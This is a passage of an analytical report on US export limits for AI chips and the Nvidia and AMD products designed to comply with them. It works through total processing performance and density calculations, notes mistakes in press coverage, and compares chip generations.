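# Independent performance analysis of AI chips designed to comply with US export rules

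## The export limits, the chips built to meet them and the claims made for them

Since October 2022 the United States has limited the AI chips that companies may sell to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for such chips, and its smaller rival AMD have kept selling there with products that stay just under the limits. A compliance-designed chip has specifications chosen by its maker to keep it outside the US rules, or under a milder part of them. The maker usually starts with an existing product and cuts only one or two of its capabilities.

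Outside analysts try to work out which capabilities a compliant chip has lost and which it has kept, using data sheets, the text of the rules, test programs and sometimes the opened hardware. This matters because the rules are meant to hold back what China can do with AI, but they limit only a handful of numbers, and a chip can meet those limits and still be very useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has already changed its chip limits once because products that met them were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had banned.

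### What a data sheet lists

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The main figure on a chip's data sheet is therefore how many trillions of arithmetic operations it can perform each second. This peak speed depends on the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while AI models can use 16, 8 or even 4. A given area of silicon can perform more operations when each number has fewer bits, so one chip has several peak speeds. A comparison between two chips is useful only if both figures are for the same precision.

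A chip's peak speed is a calculated maximum. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the matrix units that Nvidia introduced in 2017 in its graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI now runs. Each unit multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Each step counts as two operations, so the peak speed is 128 operations per cycle multiplied by the number of units and the clock rate. Real programs run slower, sometimes much slower, because the units spend part of their time waiting for data.

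Many data sheets list a second performance figure for "sparse" matrices. Since 2020 Nvidia's matrix units have had a shortcut for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The sparse figure assumes such a matrix and is usually twice the ordinary, "dense" one. The limits in US law apply to the dense figure, so using the sparse one by mistake overstates the chip's performance.

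A chip's memory is measured by its size and its bandwidth. Size, in gigabytes, determines how large a model, or part of a model, the chip can hold. Bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read or write each second. Most of Nvidia's data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor, while desktop and workstation chips use a cheaper, slower kind called GDDR. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took well over three years to double. Memory therefore limits the speed of programs more and more often, and a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can be a better product than its arithmetic speed alone would indicate.

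Interconnect bandwidth is the maximum rate at which a chip can exchange data with other chips. Developers of large models spread the work over hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results continually over links such as Nvidia's NVLink. The usual figure is the total for both directions, so 600 gigabytes per second means 300 each way.

The last two quantities on the list are die area and power. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits, and its area shows how much silicon the maker needed to reach a given speed. Nvidia's dies had grown close to the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print, so since its Blackwell generation of 2024 the company has joined several dies in one product. Power, measured in watts, determines how much electricity and cooling a data centre must supply. The US limits have taken die area into account since 2023, but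 they do not cover power.

### The rules and the products that followed

Nvidia and AMD disclosed in late August 2022 that the Commerce Department had put their most advanced chips under export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the general rule on 7 October in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a compute threshold and an input/output threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives the compute threshold as 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

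Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, had an input/output rate exactly at the rule's limit. A month after the rule, the Reuters reporter Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found Chinese server makers advertising a replacement called the A800. A distributor's website listed its chip-to-chip rate as 400 gigabytes per second. Cutting the link speed by a third let Nvidia meet the rule without slowing the arithmetic units. Nvidia also made a Chinese version of the H100, the A100's successor, called the H800.

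The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the agency had learned of chips outside the original limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule replaced the interconnect test with two scores: total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision at which it reaches that speed, and performance density, which divides TPP by die area. The density score is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the TPP limit, to get the same computing power. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), which announced the change, described the density limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

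Under the 2023 rule, exporters of certain chips just below the main limit could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether the sale needed a licence. The rule also exempted chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP was below the top threshold.

The ban now covered the A800 and H800. Quartz reports that Nvidia responded with three more compliant chips. The most important was the H20, a cut-down version of the H200, which Nvidia sells in other markets.

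The government set the next limits by private letter, telling Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to ship the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) stated in a securities filing that the requirement covers the H20 and any other chip that achieves its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 came under the same restriction. The new limits restored the interconnect test, which BIS had dropped eighteen months earlier, and added memory bandwidth, which the two earlier rules had not restricted. Nvidia's filing contains no figures, but press reports have put the memory limit at 1.4 terabytes per second. Outside analysts can read the 2022 and 2023 limits in the Federal Register, but to check a chip against the 2025 limits they must rely on what the letters' recipients or the press have disclosed.

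Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration signalled in late July that it might allow H20 sales after all. China then refused to let the chip in.

On 8 December 2025 the administration went much further, announcing that it would approve sales of the H200. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's. Donald Trump had declined to allow the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip made for China. The H200 is an ordinary commercial product, which the government became willing to license without a redesign to comply with the export rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change shrank the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, a reduction by a factor of about 6.7, which fits McGuire's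 figure. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the policy, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and attaching conditions, including independent testing.

All of these measures concerned the supply of the chips themselves. Since October 2023 the licence requirement had also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a firm could not avoid it by ordering controlled chips through one. But Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while data centres there served customers in China.

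A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centres count together towards that total. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that operators already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, which works out at 16,000 TPP per chip.

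This rule takes a score invented to classify single chips and totals it across whole buildings. It covers only chips already in the controlled classes, so a chip designed to fall outside them does not need the new licence unless BIS specifically informs a supplier otherwise.

| Date | Rule or decision | Chips affected | What Nvidia offered China next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Compute and interconnect limits, applied together | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
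| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | A800, H800 | H20 and two others |
| April 2025 | Letters on memory and interconnect bandwidth | H20, AMD's MI308 | B30A (Trump declined to allow it) |
| December 2025, formal rule January 2026 | Case-by-case licences | H200 | The ordinary H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Controlled chips outside China | RTX Pro 5500, a desktop chip unveiled two months before the rule |

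### What the manufacturers claim

When Reuters asked about the A800 in November 2022, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that it met "the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control" and that it "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Manufacturers and the press make two more claims about such chips: that they are much weaker than the unrestricted products, and that they are for desktop computers or games, not data centres. These four claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support another.

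The manufacturer initially does its own calculation to check whether a chip meets the legal limits. Nvidia would not tell Lee whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800, and even an exporter that uses the 2023 notification procedure does not first need an official classification from BIS. If the limits are public and the data sheet is accurate, an outsider can repeat the manufacturer's calculation and should get the same answer.

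Whether a chip is compliant also depends on the date. The H800 did not change between September and December 2023, but by December it was a controlled item. "Compliant" means only that a chip met the rule in force on the day of sale, and it implies very little about how good the chip is.

How much weaker the chip is depends on the job. Wayne Lam, an analyst at the technology research firm CCS Insight, told Lee that the A800 was "a repackaged A100 GPU" and that its slower links were a clear downgrade for a data centre in which thousands of chips work together. Lam based this on specifications that Reuters had shared. A year later BIS concluded that some chips not covered by its limits were nearly as capable of training AI models as the restricted chips. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek used H800s to train models that Quartz said "rattled Silicon Valley".

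These judgements are compatible. The links were a third slower, but a developer who arranges the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they are calculating, will lose much less than a third of the overall speed. Finding out how much performance a buyer loses therefore takes a measurement, or at least a model of the workload, as well as the specification.

Unlike the chips before it, the H20 was limited in its arithmetic performance. Verdict (2025), drawing on Bloomberg, described it as deliberately weaker than Nvidia's flagships for training models but suitable for inference, the running of a finished model. That description is fair but incomplete. "Much weaker" was true of the H20's arithmetic but misleading about the chip as a whole, because its memory and interconnect bandwidth were still strong. The US government cited both when it restricted the H20 in April 2025,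 according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025).

Nvidia's claim that the cut is permanent is about the chip's engineering, and the company chose the word "programmed" deliberately. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records that the 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate. The rule would therefore have covered a chip whose full speed could be restored by a software update. Nvidia made a slightly stronger claim to AI Business, whose *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports the company as saying that the A800's hardware ensures the chip always stays within the limit.

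Neither statement explains how Nvidia disabled the links. It could have done so in the silicon, the package around it, the circuit board or the firmware (the low-level software that starts the chip), and some of these changes would be much harder to reverse than others. Finding out requires examining the chip or trying to restore the links, because a data sheet is not enough. A failed attempt would show only that the method tried did not work.

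The claim about intended use has legal effect. Under the 2023 rule, a chip of middling performance can escape control if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The maker controls how the chip is marketed but not where buyers install it.

The RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia unveiled in September 2026, complies with the export rules. It is a desktop chip, but companies including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, found in early tests that large numbers of these chips linked together can pretrain small AI models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*, which relays reporting by The Information. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and uses the most computing power. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 10 million of the chips, while Nvidia plans to make 6 million over the next one to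 two years. Buyers have also asked server manufacturers to boost the chip's performance.

An order for 10 million workstation cards is too large to be meant for workstations. Nvidia had also been developing a server rack for 256 of the cards, but the project is on hold while the company waits for guidance from Washington and Beijing. These facts don't make the chip illegal, and its limited memory makes it a poor substitute for a data-centre product. But analysts can learn more about its intended use from orders and server designs than from its name.

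Nvidia also has a strong financial incentive to describe the H20 as compliant and harmless to the government and as powerful to customers. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter in which the licence requirement began, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use.

### Who checks the claims

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, is one of the best-known independent analysts. It studies both individual products and factory output. For example, it estimated that in 2025 Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

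Academic groups work more slowly and explain their methods. As part of a longer study of technical progress, Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled the specifications of Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and measured the gap that export rules create.

Think tanks write for policymakers and often argue for a particular policy. McGuire compares Nvidia's chips with Huawei's using the two companies' published specifications and roadmaps, and concludes that the controls should stay. McGuire previously worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, and so has both knowledge of the rules and a stake in their success. Anyone can redo the arithmetic, but the figures come from the manufacturers,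 so this kind of comparison cannot reveal errors in their data sheets.

Detecting that requires access to the chips. Reviewers and some research groups obtain them and run test programs, but this is difficult because the chips are sold mainly in China and mostly in whole servers.

Since January 2026, third-party laboratories in the United States have also had an official role in checking chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists their testing among the conditions for case-by-case review of chips such as the H200. The laboratories are paid for this work and, unlike the other checkers, can hold up a sale.

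## Computing the legal score from a data sheet

An outsider checking a claim of compliance with the 2023 limits needs the chip's peak speed, its die area and entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of goods that may need an export licence. The arithmetic is short. The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the entry in 2023, partly to simplify the calculation after commenters complained that the 2022 rule was too complex. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) republished the entry and its technical notes in January 2025. That text was still in force in April 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline in one of the notes.

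### The two formulas

The notes define total processing performance as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Data sheets already count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed printed on the data sheet. In practice an analyst multiplies the printed speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or TFLOPS for the floating-point numbers that most AI models use) by the number of bits. BIS gives two examples that score exactly 4,800: 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and 300 trillion at 16 bits. The 8-bit example matches the compute threshold of the 2022 rule, so the old limit lives on in new units.

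Multiplying by the bit length puts different precisions on one scale. A matrix unit can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so the product stays the same. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists the H20's matrix units at 296 TFLOPS at 8 bits, 148 at 16 and 74 at 32, each of which gives a TPP of 2,368.

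If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts. BIS uses only dense speeds, and it uses the theoretical maximum, which it assumes is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Laboratory measurements therefore don't affect the score, and a manufacturer that exaggerates a chip's speed in its brochure makes the chip harder to export.

In the notes, BIS says to add together the scores of all the processing units on a chip. This could mislead a reader who takes it literally, because Nvidia's chips have ordinary arithmetic units as well as matrix units. The H20's ordinary units reach 44 TFLOPS at 32 bits, which would add 1,408 to its score and take it far past 2,400. Tom's Hardware does not add them, and neither do Del Sozzo and colleagues, who count only the matrix units where a chip has them, reasoning that the two speeds cannot be added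 together.

The other score is simpler:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes every logic die in the product made with a process that uses non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon and are used in all advanced processors. It includes memory built into the processor die but not memory dies stacked beside the processor. BIS counts "all die area" of the logic dies and does not subtract circuits that the manufacturer has switched off, so idle silicon lowers a chip's performance density just as much as working silicon. A manufacturer could not lower the density by adding a cheap die from an old planar process, because that die's area would not count.

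### The thresholds

A chip belongs to the stricter class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. It belongs to the milder class, 3A090.b, if its TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and its density is from 1.6 up to 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is from 3.2 up to 5.92. Data-centre chips in the milder class qualify for the notification procedure. A separate class, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory but exempts memory that shares a package with a processor, so it doesn't affect a product like the H20.

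These conditions are awkward to hold in mind together. They become easier when rearranged to give the highest score that a data-centre chip of a given size can have while staying out of both classes:

| Applicable die area | TPP must stay below |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 mm² | 1,600 |
| 500 to 750 mm² | 3.2 × the area |
| 750 to 1,500 mm² | 2,400 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 mm² | 1.6 × the area |
| Over 3,000 mm² | 4,800 |

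A larger die raises the permitted score only in certain size ranges, and between 750 and 1,500 square millimetres extra area makes no difference. Joining dies in one product is also a poor way around the limit. Two dies of 814 square millimetres each, the size of the H100's, could have almost 2,400 TPP each as separate chips, or almost 4,800 in total. In a single package, their combined TPP would have to stay below about 2,605.

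The exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres covers any TPP below 4,800. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia's L4, a data-centre card, and its GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, both score 1,936, but only the L4 needs a licence for China. The faster RTX 4090 scores 5,280, which is too high for the exemption. A chip's TPP does not determine whether it counts as a data-centre product. Thea Kendler, then the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, explained that technical characteristics could make a card a data-centre product even if the manufacturer did not market it as one. Tom's Hardware took this to include an RTX 4070 Ti with cooling suited to a server.

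### Working through the chips

The H100 has a dense 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOPS, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the main limit. This is enough to show that the chip is over the limit, so an analyst doesn't need to look up the die area. That area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4, also more than three times the density limit.

The H20 uses the same die design as the H100, which Nvidia calls GH100. At 148 TFLOPS, it scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15% of the H100's score and 32 points, or two TFLOPS, short of 2,400. With a score below 2,400, it stays outside the milder class only if its density is under 3.2, which requires a die larger than 2,368 ÷ 3.2 = 740 square millimetres. The H20's die is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9.

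So the H20 complies partly because its die includes silicon that it does not use for arithmetic. A new chip with the same speed on a smaller, cheaper die would have needed a licence. At 400 square millimetres, its density would have been 5.92, enough for the stricter class. Nvidia probably kept the large die to save the cost of developing another design, rather than to lower the density.

The waste serves a purpose for the government. A buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, which takes about 5,400 square millimetres of advanced silicon instead of 814, plus seven sets of memory. The density limit therefore made the H20 an expensive way to build a large computer, at least for arithmetic.

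The L20 and L2, which accompanied the H20, belong to a different Nvidia generation, Ada Lovelace. The L20's 119.5 TFLOPS at 16 bits give it a score of 1,912. Tom's Hardware lists its density as 3.13, which implies a die of about 611 square millimetres. The die must be at least 598 square millimetres to stay under the density limit of 3.2, so the margin is around 2%. The L20 uses the same die design as the RTX 4090 and has a little over a third of its score.

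The L2 falls outside the rule because its 96.5 TFLOPS give a score of 1,544, below the threshold of 1,600. Its die measures 294 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 5.25, high enough for the milder class if the score had reached the threshold. The L4, built on the same die design, scores 1,936 with a density of 6.6 and falls into the stricter class. Nvidia had to cut the L4's speed by only a fifth to make a product that the rule does not cover.

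| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Ceiling for that die | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 2,400 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 2,400 | Outside |
| L20 | 1,912 | about 611 | 3.13 | about 1,955 | Outside |
| L4 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | 1,600 | 3A090.a |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.25 | 1,600 | Outside |

Each of the three Chinese products is limited by a different threshold, and each reaches between 96% and 99% of the score allowed for its die, which seems unlikely to be an accident. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density" in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, the SemiAnalysis article that first published the specifications.

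Patrick Moorhead, the head of the research firm Moor Insights and Strategy, was annoyed by the word "circumvent" in their title. Tom's Hardware quotes him as calling the idea that Nvidia was trying to get round the rules "laughable". The two sides did not dispute any numbers. Nvidia had designed its chips to come close to the limits without exceeding them, and whether that counts as obeying the rule or evading it depends on what one thinks the rule was for.

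### What a correct score proves

If the data sheet is accurate, a correct calculation proves that the chip is outside 3A090 on paper. The H20 at first had no public data sheet. Patel told Fierce Electronics that the specifications had come from a "Taiwan source", and Nvidia would not comment on their accuracy. Even a prospective customer could have trouble finding an official data sheet. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a user called 12150073 asked on Nvidia's developer forum where to find one, having seen the figures only on unofficial websites, and was told to try Nvidia's sales team.

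The leaked numbers seem to have been accurate. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still used 296 TFLOPS at 8 bits for the H20 two years later. This is weak evidence, since later tables may have copied earlier ones.

The problem goes beyond one chip made for China. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's public documentation for its newest generations is less complete than it used to be, with more about AI performance and less about everything else. They had to infer some specifications in their data set. An outside analyst calculating a recent chip's legal score may therefore be using a whole server's figure divided by the number of chips in it.

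BIS does not accept every data sheet. Its January 2025 rule covers the factories that make and package advanced chips, which may not know that a designer is hiding a chip's true performance. These factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. A data sheet with the two scores is enough only if it comes from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Alternatively, a factory that packages the chip itself, or an approved packaging company, can attest that the finished product contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. It can estimate this number from the die's area and the number of transistors the manufacturing process fits into each square millimetre. The estimate is crude, but it does not depend on the speed the customer reports.

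Outside analysts could borrow that idea as a rough check on a suspicious data sheet, but they could not use a transistor count to tell an H20 from an H100, because disabling most of a die's arithmetic does not change the number of transistors on it. They would have to run the chip to tell the two apart.

A passing score no longer guarantees that a company may ship the chip. The H20 passes both tests today, as it did in 2023, but the April 2025 letter restricts it.

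The score is also a poor guide to how useful a chip is. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched through possible chip designs that comply with the limits and estimated their speed on large language models. The best designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at reading a prompt and 27% faster at generating the answer. Nobody has manufactured these designs, but they show that the limits leave architects plenty of room to improve performance. Ning and Wentzlaff also found that adding architectural features to the calculation gave a much narrower range of predicted performance than using theoretical compute alone.

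### How the sum goes wrong

The formulas require only multiplication and division, yet press coverage of these chips in November 2023 contains several wrong answers. In the most instructive case, a Tom's Hardware article mistook the H100's 989 TFLOPS for a sparse figure, halved it and multiplied by 16 to get 7,912, half the true score. The article still reached the right conclusion because 7,912 is well above the main limit of 4,800. But the same mistake would have made a chip with a true score between 4,800 and 9,600 appear to fall below that limit. The article's calculations for the RTX 4090 and the L4 are correct, so the writer understood the method but misread a label.

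Sparse and dense speeds are easy to confuse on a data sheet because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, and so does sparsity. The same number can therefore have two meanings. For the H100, 1,979 TFLOPS is both the sparse 16-bit speed and the dense 8-bit speed. For the H20, that number is 296 TFLOPS. An analyst who multiplied the H20's sparse 16-bit speed by 16 would get a score of 4,736 and a density of 5.8, and would wrongly put the chip in the milder controlled class.

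An analyst can quickly catch this by calculating the score at both 8 and 16 bits and comparing the results. For most chips of these generations, the two should match, apart from rounding. The H100's 8-bit speed gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is eight points from the 16-bit result and far from 7,912.

An error or assumption matters less in a ratio, as long as both numbers share it. Wccftech compared the sparse speeds of the H100 and H20, 1,979 and 296, and got 6.68. Dense speeds give the same ratio because sparsity doubles both figures. Fierce Electronics, however, reported that the H100 was capable of "nearly 20 times the teraFLOPS" of the H20. It did not explain the figure, but the H100's density is 19.4, so someone most likely mistook a density for a ratio. Dividing the H100's density by the H20's, 19.4 by 2.9, would have given the correct ratio of about 6.7, because the two chips have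 the same die area.

Both outlets also gave the H20's memory bandwidth in terabits per second instead of terabytes, which are eight times as large. Fierce Electronics wrote 4.0 "Tbps" and Wccftech wrote "Tb/s". Taken literally, their figure would make the H20's memory slower than the L20's, when it is more than four times as fast. Wccftech gave density in the wrong unit, "TFLOPs/die", and assigned all three chips to the H100's generation. Anyone who therefore used the H100's die area for the L20 would get a density of 2.3 instead of 3.13.

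More careful writers can still give readers the wrong ratio. IFP's summary describes the H200 as "almost 6x as powerful as the H20", but its own 8-bit figures for the two chips, 1,979 and 296, give a ratio of 6.7. IFP may have calculated that the H200 is 5.7 times more powerful and then written this as 5.7 times as powerful. IFP also puts the H100 and H200 almost ten times above the TPP thresholds. This is true of the 1,600 threshold, which applies only together with a density condition. Their TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold, which applies regardless of density.

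The confusion of dense and sparse speeds continues with chips newer than the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* compares two chips of the Blackwell generation, the B200 and the newer B300. Its table lists a 16-bit speed of 2.25 petaflops for the B200 (a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops) and 5 for the B300. The B200's figure is dense and the B300's is sparse, so the B300 wrongly appears to be more than twice as fast. Nvidia lists the same 16-bit speed for a board of eight of either chip.

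### Comparing chips of different generations

People also use TPP to measure the performance gap between two chips. This works well for the H100 and H20, which have the same design and support the same precisions, but less well when one chip is much newer.

The gaps of 23.6 and 3.54 times that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated are the ratios of the B300's TPP to those of the H20 and H200. They list the B300 at 14,000 dense TFLOPS at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 56,000. Dividing that by the H20's TPP of 2,368 gives 23.6, and dividing it by 15,824, the TPP of both the H200 and the H100, gives 3.54.

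The H20 and H200 cannot calculate in 4-bit formats, so the gap compares the B300's 4-bit arithmetic with their 8- or 16-bit arithmetic. This matters because the B300 breaks the usual pattern, in which halving the bits doubles the speed and leaves the score unchanged. The B200 follows that pattern and scores 36,000 at 4, 8 and 16 bits. For the B300, Nvidia raised only the 4-bit speed, by half. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists that speed as 13,500 dense TFLOPS, with 8-bit and 16-bit speeds no higher than the B200's.

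At 16 bits the B300 reaches 2,250 dense TFLOPS, so its score is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. That is 15.2 times the H20's score and about 2.3 times the H200's.

| Figure used for the B300 | TPP | Gap to H20 | Gap to H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 56,000 | 23.6 | 3.54 |
| 13,500 TFLOPS at 4 bits (SemiAnalysis) | 54,000 | 22.8 | 3.41 |
| 2,250 TFLOPS at 16 bits | 36,000 | 15.2 | 2.28 |

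So more than a third of the published gap comes from the 4-bit format. The small difference between 14,000 and 13,500 looks like rounding, since NVIDIA's figure for a board of eight B300s is 108 petaflops, or 13.5 per chip. IFP puts the GB300, a version of the chip for larger systems, at 15,000, so a chip's name does not always determine its score.

Del Sozzo and colleagues used the highest score, as the regulation requires. This is a little odd, because elsewhere in their study they criticise "Huang's law" for mixing 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones. The law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, is a claim about the rapid progress of the company's chips, and they calculate that the mixing nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Their own trend lines keep each precision separate, which the legal score does not allow.

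The effect of the policy change does not depend on any of this. The gap shrank by a factor of 6.7 at either precision, because the B300 appears in both comparisons and cancels out, leaving the ratio of the H200 to the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues also note that the new gap equals the one they found under the 2022 rule. This is partly because the best exportable chip under that rule, the H800, had the same AI arithmetic as the H100 and therefore as the H200.

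The fairer precision for comparing the chips depends on what developers do with them. IFP argued in December 2025 that TPP exaggerates the newer chip's advantage because it treats 4-bit and 8-bit operations as equivalent, which they are not for many AI tasks. Shorter numbers lead to more calculation errors. IFP knew of no flagship model trained in 4-bit arithmetic, and the industry experts it spoke to said companies were not yet using the B300's extra 4-bit speed for training. That speed gave only a partial advantage for running finished models, since an older chip can store a model in 4 bits and do the calculations in 8. IFP expected 4-bit arithmetic to become more common, and as it does, the fairer figure for the B300's advantage will move from 2.3 towards 3.54.

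The gap narrows further when price is included. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 delivers 5.16 times the performance per dollar of the H20 and 2.57 times that of the H200. Without the 4-bit format, these ratios fall to about 3.3 and 1.7. IFP, using 8-bit speeds and its own prices, estimated that the H200 delivers 70% as much training performance per dollar as the B300, which makes the B300 about 1.4 times as good. The two groups' comparisons of the B300 and H200 are therefore fairly close when 4-bit speeds are excluded, even though their price data differ.

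The choice of precision hardly matters for the B300's legal classification, because the chip is far above every threshold at both 16 and 4 bits, including the 21,000 TPP threshold that the January 2026 rule sets for licensed chips. But the choice is becoming more important for measuring the gap. GIGABYTE, a server manufacturer, gives preliminary specifications for a system of 72 chips from Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell. The dense speeds per chip are 4,000 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 17,500 at 8 bits and 35,000 at 4 bits. The 16-bit score is 64,000, about four times the H200's, while the 8-bit and 4-bit scores are both 140,000, or 8.8 times the H200's. GIGABYTE also lists a higher 4-bit speed for running trained models, 50,000 TFLOPS per chip, but does not mark it as dense. If BIS accepted that figure, the score would be 200,000, or 12.6 times the H200's.

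## What each compliant chip kept and what it lost

A TPP figure measures only a chip's matrix arithmetic. To find out what a buyer gets, an analyst has to compare the compliant chip's full specification with that of its parent, the product the manufacturer adapted. Nvidia has now adapted chips to three different sets of limits, cutting different capabilities for each.

### The A800 and H800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if both its arithmetic and its links were fast, so slowing the links was enough to avoid the requirement. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon in the A800 and H800 as basically identical to that in the A100 and H100. The A800 kept the A100's 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, but its NVLink speed fell from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,824, but its NVLink speed fell by more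 than half, from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

The rule counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to memory. Nvidia left eight NVLink connections on each chip, which at 50 gigabytes per second each come to 400. PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a server's main processor and the cards plugged into it, adds 64 on the A800 and 128 on the H800. That brings the totals to about 464 and 528, below the limit of 600. By this count, Nvidia could have left ten NVLink connections on the A800 and nine on the H800. It set its later chips much closer to the limit.

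The H800 also lost nearly all of its 64-bit arithmetic, falling from 67 TFLOPS to about 1. The chip limits did not require this cut, because the H800's slower links already exempted it. A likely reason is that the 2022 rule also restricted exports for supercomputers and defined a supercomputer partly by its 64-bit speed. AI developers hardly use 64-bit numbers, so the loss barely affected them. But for a laboratory that runs physical simulations, the H800 was worse than the older A800, which kept its 64-bit units.

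### Biren's eighth link

Biren, a chip designer in Shanghai, responded to the 2022 rule in this way before Nvidia did. Its processors were made in Taiwan by TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, which had to follow the US rule. In October 2022 Biren changed the interconnect figure it published for its best chip, the BR100. SemiAnalysis worked out why in *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*.

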